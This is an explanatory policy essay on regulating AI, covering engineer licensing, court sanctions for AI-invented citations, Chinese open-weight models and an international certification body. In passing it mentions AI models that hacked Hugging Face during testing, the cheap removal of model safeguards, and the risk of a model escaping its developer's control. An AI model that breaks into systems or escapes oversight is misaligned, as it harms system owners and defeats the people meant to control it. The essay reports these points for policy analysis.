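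NCEES, the council that runs the national engineering exams, counted 81 candidates in the software exam's first five sittings. In April 2017, the exam had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row. It ended the software exam after April 2019.

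Tim Miller, who ran the council's exams, told NSPE that few software graduates were taking even the first exam, on fundamentals. He added that it is hard to attract candidates if state boards don't regulate the profession. Most states, including Texas, exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. A programmer at a software company in Austin could therefore work there for a whole career without a licence, which would have taken months of study to earn. Employers rarely asked for one, and no official had to see an engineer's seal before the software went on sale.

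The exam's failure is poor evidence about whether licensing makes software safer, because licensed engineers were so rare. It does suggest that few people will get a licence unless the law or an employer requires it.

### Sharma's licence for AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, would make the licence compulsory for anyone who builds commercial AI products. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma argues that companies profit from releasing products quickly and regulators lack the expertise to stop bad ones, so engineers need the power to refuse. One example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers built during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested them, but some hospitals were already using them on patients.

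The proposal has five main parts:

1. Universities would add compulsory courses on safety, security and ethics to their AI degrees.
2. Congress would create one federal licensing board, with as many members from outside the practising profession as from inside it.
3. The board would define AI engineering. Training a model would count, but the board would have to decide about compiling data and testing. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would not need a licence.
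4. The board and professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model is the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which thousands of experts spent six years preparing.
5. A tribunal would hear complaints from colleagues and the public, and could fine engineers, restrict their work or revoke their licences. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards if engineers proved reluctant to punish one another.

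People harmed by a product could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had no contract with the engineer. The court would apply the customary care test, comparing the engineer's decision with what other experts describe as accepted practice in the field. An engineer who followed a minority view would not be liable if responsible experts supported it. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a reason not to demand reckless work.

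A standard of customary care could also protect bad habits. Under that standard, the court in the *T.J. Hooper* case would have had to accept the tugboat industry's practice of sailing without radios. If no AI developer ran a particular safety test, an engineer who skipped it would have a strong defence.

The exemption for research would need careful wording too. The engineers testing the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, for example, might say they were doing research. The board could close this gap by requiring a licence to train any model that a company intends to sell.

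### Objections and replies

Bryan Choi, another law professor, has suggested holding software developers to a professional standard in malpractice cases, but doubts that such a standard suits AI engineers, whose field is young and has few agreed standards. In 1999, the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, made a similar objection to licensing software engineers.

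Sharma replies that a profession matures by having to agree on standards. In the mid-1800s perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and doctors still prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. Standards can forbid the worst practices before experts agree on the best ones. This is a good argument for a rule such as "test the model before release", but it is less convincing for an entry exam. The campaign for the software exam began six years before the exam was first given, and an AI exam that took as long to introduce could test methods that engineers had already abandoned.

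A second difficulty is that hundreds of people may work on one model. Sharma responds by citing the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part, but the American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee held that whoever seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Under a similar rule, whoever approved an AI product would be responsible for everything from its training data to its safety tests.

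Requiring someone to sign off on a model would settle who is to blame, but that person may be unable to check the work. A structural engineer can recalculate the load on a beam, but nobody can check a trained model that way. The company would also choose who signs, as Boeing chose the employees who approved designs for the FAA.

AI models now write most of the code at the leading developers, which was not true when Sharma drafted the proposal. The Hyatt rule could cover this code by making the signer answer for it regardless of who or what wrote it. But models can produce code faster than anyone can read it, so the signer would have to rely on automated checks, often by other models.

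Licensing can also be used to keep competitors out. Sharma concedes that some American licences are hard to justify: on average, cosmetologists need ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. The proposal's remedies are antitrust enforcement and board members from outside the profession. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's case against North Carolina's dental board, which had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth.

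In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) had "mixed feelings" about the proposal. He saw its appeal but wrote, without giving reasons, that it "never seemed feasible". Some readers gave reasons in the comments. One asked how anyone could enforce a licence when people can download a model made anywhere in the world. Another asked how licensing in one country would prevent human extinction if other countries didn't require it.

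### Lawyers who cite cases that AI invented

Lawyers are already responsible for AI's mistakes in documents they sign. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on ChatGPT and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the judge asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Lawyers have long been responsible for the accuracy of their filings, as KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) explains, so courts needed no new AI law to penalise them for AI errors in those filings. The rule is also easy to enforce, because the opposing lawyer has a reason to look up each citation and can do so in minutes. People outside an AI company rarely check its engineers' decisions in this way.

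#### Where the cases are

Damien Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, keeps a worldwide database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) gave a breakdown in June, when the database held 1,600 cases from 35 countries:

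| Country | Cases | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,116 | 70% |
| Canada | 173 | 11% |
| Australia | 74 | 5% |
| Britain | 59 | 4% |
| 31 other countries | 178 | 11% |

The total had risen to 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin told Robert that American court records are easier to obtain, so the table doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless than others.

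Many of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases in October, 587 involving lawyers and 885 involving people representing themselves. SUD.UA's *Canadian Lawyer Fined $31,000 for Fabricated AI Court Precedents* cites a separate database in which lawyers account for only 19% of Canadian cases. People who represent themselves have no licence to lose, though judges can fine them or dismiss their claims.

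#### What the lawyers lost

Most penalties are modest. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, about one in five. The median sum recorded in the database was $3,000, including awards of the other side's legal fees. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports that courts referred 59 of the 524 American cases from 2025 to disciplinary authorities. The 524 include cases without lawyers.

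The heaviest penalties are much worse. One Oregon case cost about $110,000. In New York, a judge found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist, and the lawyer filed more false citations after a warning. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered judgment against the client because of the lawyer's misconduct and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,878 in fees and costs.

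Some lawyers have been suspended in cases involving AI. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on 24 November 2026. AI was only part of the reason, because the lawyer also owed more than $647,000 in judgments for neglecting clients, incompetent work and false statements to courts. An Ontario tribunal temporarily suspended a lawyer after finding that she had lied about using ChatGPT. That may be the first Canadian suspension based partly on AI use, according to Mach's *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license* (2026).

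Lying about the error often makes the penalty worse. In June, a federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months and said it might have been more lenient if the lawyers in the case had disclosed their use of AI and apologised.

#### Whether discipline is working

Charlotin's count of new cases has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. It appears to be falling further in the fourth quarter, with 117 cases recorded by 23 November, though he may still find more from those weeks.

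Charlotin told Robert that better AI models and tools are the main reason. The timing supports him. Judges had been fining lawyers since 2023, with plenty of publicity, but American cases rose from 11 that year to 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025. Discipline may have kept the numbers from rising even faster, but the database offers little evidence that the threat of losing a licence changed how most lawyers work.

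Some errors may also have become harder to spot. The Ohio lawyer cited four invented cases and misrepresented seven real ones. A search shows at once that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's warning that the risks of using AI in litigation now go beyond invented material.

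### New Jersey's bill for other professions

Few professions have rules on AI as clear as lawyers' duty to check citations. New Jersey's bill A4731 would require a state agency to write a model policy on generative AI within six months of enactment. The state's licensing boards, including those for doctors, engineers and accountants, would then have about nine months to adapt the policy to their professions and adopt it. Mondaq reports that the bill has cleared two committees and is waiting in a third, but neither chamber has passed it.

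The bill would set a deadline for boards that have done nothing. But it doesn't define a violation or set a penalty, so two boards could treat the same conduct differently. A pharmacist who checks AI's advice on a dose and an engineer who approves an AI-generated design also need different instructions, and a policy general enough to cover both may be too vague to help either. The bill covers professionals who use AI, so it would not apply to model developers unless they held a licence.

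Since June 2026, Florida's narrower rule has required anyone who signs a court filing to state that the authorities it cites exist and that the citations are accurate. The rule also covers people without a lawyer, a large group that professional discipline doesn't reach.

### How far a licence reaches

When one authority disciplines a professional, another in the same country may do so too. After a federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months, the American immigration appeals board also suspended him for six months (Mullane, 2026, *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney*).

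Professional discipline doesn't easily cross borders. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years over invented citations, according to Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026). The ban covers only that court, so the Romanian authorities decide whether she can still practise in Romania.

Under the Washington Accord of 1989, the bodies that accredit engineering degrees in more than 20 countries, including the United States, Britain, India and China, treat one another's accredited degrees as substantially equivalent. The accord does not cover licences, so an engineer with an Indian degree can use that degree to apply for a licence in Texas but still has to meet the state's other requirements. A separate agreement, the Seoul Accord, covers computing degrees. The EU goes further for some professions. A doctor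 who qualified in one member state, for example, can have that qualification recognised automatically in the others.

A developer could also avoid a national licence by moving the work abroad. A building in Houston needs a Texas engineer's seal even if the design office is in Mumbai, because the building can't leave Texas. A model isn't tied to one place, so if Congress required licences only for people who train models in the United States, an American company could do the training with staff in London.

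Congress could instead forbid the sale of any frontier model in the United States without a licensed engineer's signature. A French or Chinese developer would then need an American-licensed engineer to sign off on a model before selling it there. The requirement would be a condition of market access, like the EU's, with the same gaps for downloaded models and models a company keeps for its own use.

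### Norms that a licence could carry

A professional licence suits norms that one person can follow or break. An engineer can refuse to approve a model that has not had the required safety tests, keep honest records of test results and report a danger that managers want to hide. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but a licence could require engineers to report them. The FRONTIER Act would license organisations that verify developers' safeguards, but those licences would not give the developers' own engineers any of these duties.

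A personal duty to report might have mattered before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, when OpenAI allegedly didn't follow its reviewers' advice to tell the police. Californian psychotherapists have a legal duty to take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A similar duty for licensed reviewers would have required them to act whatever their managers decided. The licensing board would need to set a high threshold, since reports about every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police and expose many harmless users.

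A right to refuse works only if the person who holds it is willing to use it. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. After a senior manager told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, the head of engineering changed his recommendation, and seven astronauts died the next day. A licence would have given him something to lose by agreeing, but his employer could still have threatened his job, so engineers who refuse also need protection against dismissal.

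Money could also weaken the threat of losing a licence. That loss would ruin most young engineers, but someone with $20 million in company shares could retire comfortably, and might earn more by approving a release than by refusing it.

A licensing board could require an engineer to test a model for biological weapons risks, but a technical standard or a law would still have to define what result is safe enough. An engineer alone also could not protect the model's weights from theft, monitor the model for years after release or compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Those duties have to fall on the company, because it controls the budget.

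## A proposal to certify countries instead of companies

An authority can take away an engineer's licence or a company's access to a market, but only if it has power over them. A developer that sells nothing in Europe or the United States, and keeps no staff or money there, can ignore the rules of both. Authorities have a similar problem with open-weight models. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download them, and neither the developer nor its government can take the copies back.

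### Chinese models in American products

Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and American companies use them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating three of these companies. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses Alibaba models in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere built the main model of its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model.

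Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. OpenRouter's customers probably compare prices more than most, so the share may be lower in the economy as a whole. But the data leaves out companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers.

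Beijing has authority over Moonshot but not over Anysphere, which makes Cursor. If Beijing ordered Moonshot to withdraw its model, Anysphere could keep using its copy. A company can also adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where it came from.

Users can remove a model's safeguards too. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing this to the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, costs a few thousand dollars in computing. In September, an American competitor reported that the Zhipu model could write complete programs for breaking into computers about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. Within weeks of that September report, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool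 that ran on a DeepSeek model.

American open-weight models have the same weakness. Uren also finds the congressional report vague about the risks specific to Chinese models, since its warning that security tests may miss problems applies to any AI. DoorDash told the committees that it treats its models' output as untrusted.

Governments can still control users they can identify, though such controls don't affect a criminal with a private copy of a model. The US government has banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, and the committees want to bar all Chinese models from federal systems and contracts. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor's maker told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

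### China's own rules

China regulates AI more tightly than the US federal government does. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public. An official standard for testing these services lists 31 risks, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and sets pass marks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and at least 90% of a sample of its answers must be acceptable.

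Pouget and Zuhdi found no such numbers in European AI standards. But the Chinese pass marks apply to what a model writes, and many of the listed risks are political, such as content that undermines the state. A model could pass and still be able to escape its developer's control. The rules also cover only services for the public in China, so they don't apply when a company in Chicago downloads a model's weights.

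Chinese and Western AI rules overlap more than the politics suggests. China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, 11 months before the EU's similar duty began. It has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard and sometimes builds on UN texts, as with its rules for self-driving cars. A voluntary government framework from 2024, revised in 2025, warns about loss of control and about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, much as the EU's code of practice does. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments to test their models for safety.

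Chin and colleagues compared China's rules with those of Britain, South Korea and Singapore, and described a growing international consensus on judging AI by evidence and outcomes. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, funded their study. A buyer in another country still has no neutral source on how well China or California enforces its rules.

### The International AI Organization

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) to provide that judgement. It would certify countries for how well they regulate AI, in four steps:

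1. Governments agree on minimum standards for regulating AI.
2. The IAIO checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them, and certifies those that pass.
3. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They can also refuse to sell advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

One version of the standards would require each country to license developers, their largest models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. A data centre could lose its licence for renting computing power to an unlicensed developer. As an example, the researchers suggest licensing models trained with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. The proposal does not cover military AI.

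Developers would answer to their own national regulators, so international inspectors wouldn't see most technical secrets. A country that couldn't afford its own experts could ask the IAIO to inspect companies on its behalf, but the country would still have to punish any breaches itself. An IAIO certificate would cover the regulator, whereas an approval under the UN's vehicle agreement covers a product.

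International bans often weaken because each government hopes that others will enforce them. Trager and colleagues suggest making the import ban a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying uncertified AI could lose its own certificate. They admit that this would make the agreement harder to launch, and that if a large market left, others might follow.

### Whether a country would join

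A hypothetical country's companies earn $400 million a year in profit from exporting products that contain AI. Regulating to the IAIO's standard would cost the country $100 million a year, including what its companies spend on compliance. If it stays out, its companies lose the profit on everything they used to sell to members.

| Share of its exports that members buy | Yearly loss from staying out | Yearly cost of joining | Cheaper choice |
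|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 million | $100 million | Stay out |
| 25% | $100 million | $100 million | No difference |
| 50% | $200 million | $100 million | Join |

If members also withheld chips, costing the country another $50 million, joining would be cheaper than staying out once members bought more than 12.5% of its exports. Each new member makes staying out more expensive, so recruiting members is hardest at the start. Trager and colleagues would let a small group begin the scheme, and a group that included the EU and the United States would immediately be a large market for most exporters.

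The calculation leaves out the safety a country gains by regulating its own developers and the cost of the ban to members. An American company that had to replace a Chinese model with one 30 times as expensive would probably lobby against the ban.

The calculation also assumes that members can recognise uncertified AI. If they noticed it in only one product in four, a country that sold half its exports to members could expect to lose $50 million rather than $200 million by staying out, so staying out would save it money.

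### How aviation audits states

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits whether each member state can oversee its airlines and airports. Its auditors examine the national authority's laws, staff and procedures for licensing and inspection. ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern" about a country but can't ground its airlines. Other governments restrict those airlines' flights.

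America's FAA itself assesses whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards. If an authority fails, its country's airlines can't add flights to the United States, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Mexican airlines couldn't open new routes to the United States until September 2023, while their American competitors could keep expanding. Mexico changed its aviation law to regain the higher rating.

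Thailand's experience shows that governments don't simply follow ICAO. After a critical ICAO audit in 2015, Japan and South Korea refused new charter flights by Thai airlines. ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore Thailand's rating until 2025. A country with a large market might likewise rely on its own judgment instead of accepting an IAIO certificate.

Trager and colleagues note that there were 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944 and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The drop is weak evidence for auditing states, because aircraft and navigation improved enormously meanwhile and ICAO's compulsory audits began only in 1999. Auditors who assess a regulator also learn little about any single decision it makes. The FAA, for example, was among the most capable authorities in the world when it approved the 737 MAX.

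### How banks enforce the money laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments, evaluates countries against 40 recommendations on money laundering and terrorist financing. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public grey list and the worst on a black list. Banks consult the grey list even though FATF attaches no formal penalty to it.

The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) significantly increased the number of countries that made terrorist financing a crime. International banks moved resources away from listed countries, which made it more expensive for those countries to ignore FATF. The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that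 grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. These findings are strong evidence that a public list can change laws without a treaty or an official sanction.

Changing practice is harder than changing laws. Trager and colleagues cite FATF's figures that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but those figures describe laws and formal powers. In the same 2022 review, FATF found that 52% of countries had the laws needed to identify the real owners of companies, while only 9% did so effectively.

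International rules require firms that set up companies for clients to identify those clients. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether they do. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,000 emails to firms in over 180 countries, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. 48% of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. Untraceable companies were easier to get in rich countries than in tax havens, which had been under more pressure to comply.

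Politics also affects who ends up on the lists. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but turned down Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist it.

### Why AI would be harder

A renamed model inside a travel website has no label to identify it, unlike an aircraft with its registration number or a bank transfer with the sending bank's name. Members could require companies to declare which models they use and punish false declarations. This would work best for large companies, where many employees might report a lie. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

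Chips are easier to track, because few companies make the most advanced ones and they have to be physically shipped. But a country needs far fewer chips to run a downloaded model than to train its own, so a ban on chip sales would do more to stop new developers than to stop users.

Experts also haven't agreed on how to test whether a model is safe. The IAIO's auditors could confirm that a country licenses developers and employs inspectors, but they couldn't easily judge whether the tests those inspectors require make a model safe. Countries could then comply only on paper, as many do with FATF. Setting good thresholds may also require knowledge of the newest training methods, which the leading countries might refuse to share.

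Rivalry between the United States and China is probably the largest obstacle. The United States already withholds its most advanced chips from China and has announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. Under the proposal, countries would need certification to buy chips, but it wouldn't guarantee that they could. China could therefore meet every standard and still get none, which removes one of its main reasons to join.

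The United States might not qualify either, since it has no binding federal safety rules for frontier developers. If a strict IAIO refused to certify it, European members would have to ban products that contain American AI, and few of their governments would dare. If the IAIO certified it, other countries would learn that powerful members don't have to meet the standard. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries. That might persuade both powers to take part, but it would also give them influence over their own certification.

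Countries are more likely to agree on procedures than on limits. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that the United States and China might accept a common standard for incident response plans, but that safety thresholds are better suited to like-minded countries. On 20 September 2026, senior officials from the two countries pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

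### What governments have agreed so far

#### Shared tests

Several governments have set up institutes to study and test advanced AI, starting with Britain and the United States in 2023. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of such bodies. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes Kenya but not China.

In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's open-weight models and found that small differences in method could change the results. In a later exercise, published in June 2025, institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The models' safeguards tended to work slightly less well in other languages than in English, which matters to countries that rely on tests done in California. This work could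 eventually supply the shared measure of safety that the IAIO would need, but the network can't certify a country or order a developer to change a model.

#### A call for an international body

In a statement launched on 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway asked UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission among the statement's supporters. The United States and China did not sign.

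News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants, whereas the IAIO would mostly leave inspections to national regulators. The statement doesn't choose between the two designs. It is also non-binding and sets no capability thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

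#### The Paris Call

Governments and developers signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Early press reports counted six countries and ten companies. The US Treasury secretary attended the talks, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but the United States didn't sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that China, Google and Meta didn't sign either.

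The signatories promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, based partly on the network's work, and a public collection of non-sensitive test results. Governments and companies also promise to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to decline.

The Call does little about downloaded models. Developers commit to being able to shut down operations "within their control", which excludes every copy on somebody else's computer. They also "acknowledge the risk" that users will remove safeguards, but don't promise any specific response.

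*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked enforcement. The Canadian law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau agreed with the Call's contents but told Global News that it would never work unless regulators followed it up. Their criticism is fair, because the text contains no penalty and names nobody to check compliance. Even so, a shared format for test results would help a country that can't test models itself.

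#### The UN's deadline

The UN already has a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI's effects, and planned its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026 (Gokmen, 2026, *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay*). Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a developer or a country. On 23 November, at a conference in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*).

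Guterres suggested starting with common safety standards, a risk assessment system and minimum requirements for independent oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. These measures would cover the first step of the IAIO proposal and part of the second, but not the trade restrictions that would give countries a reason to comply. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.
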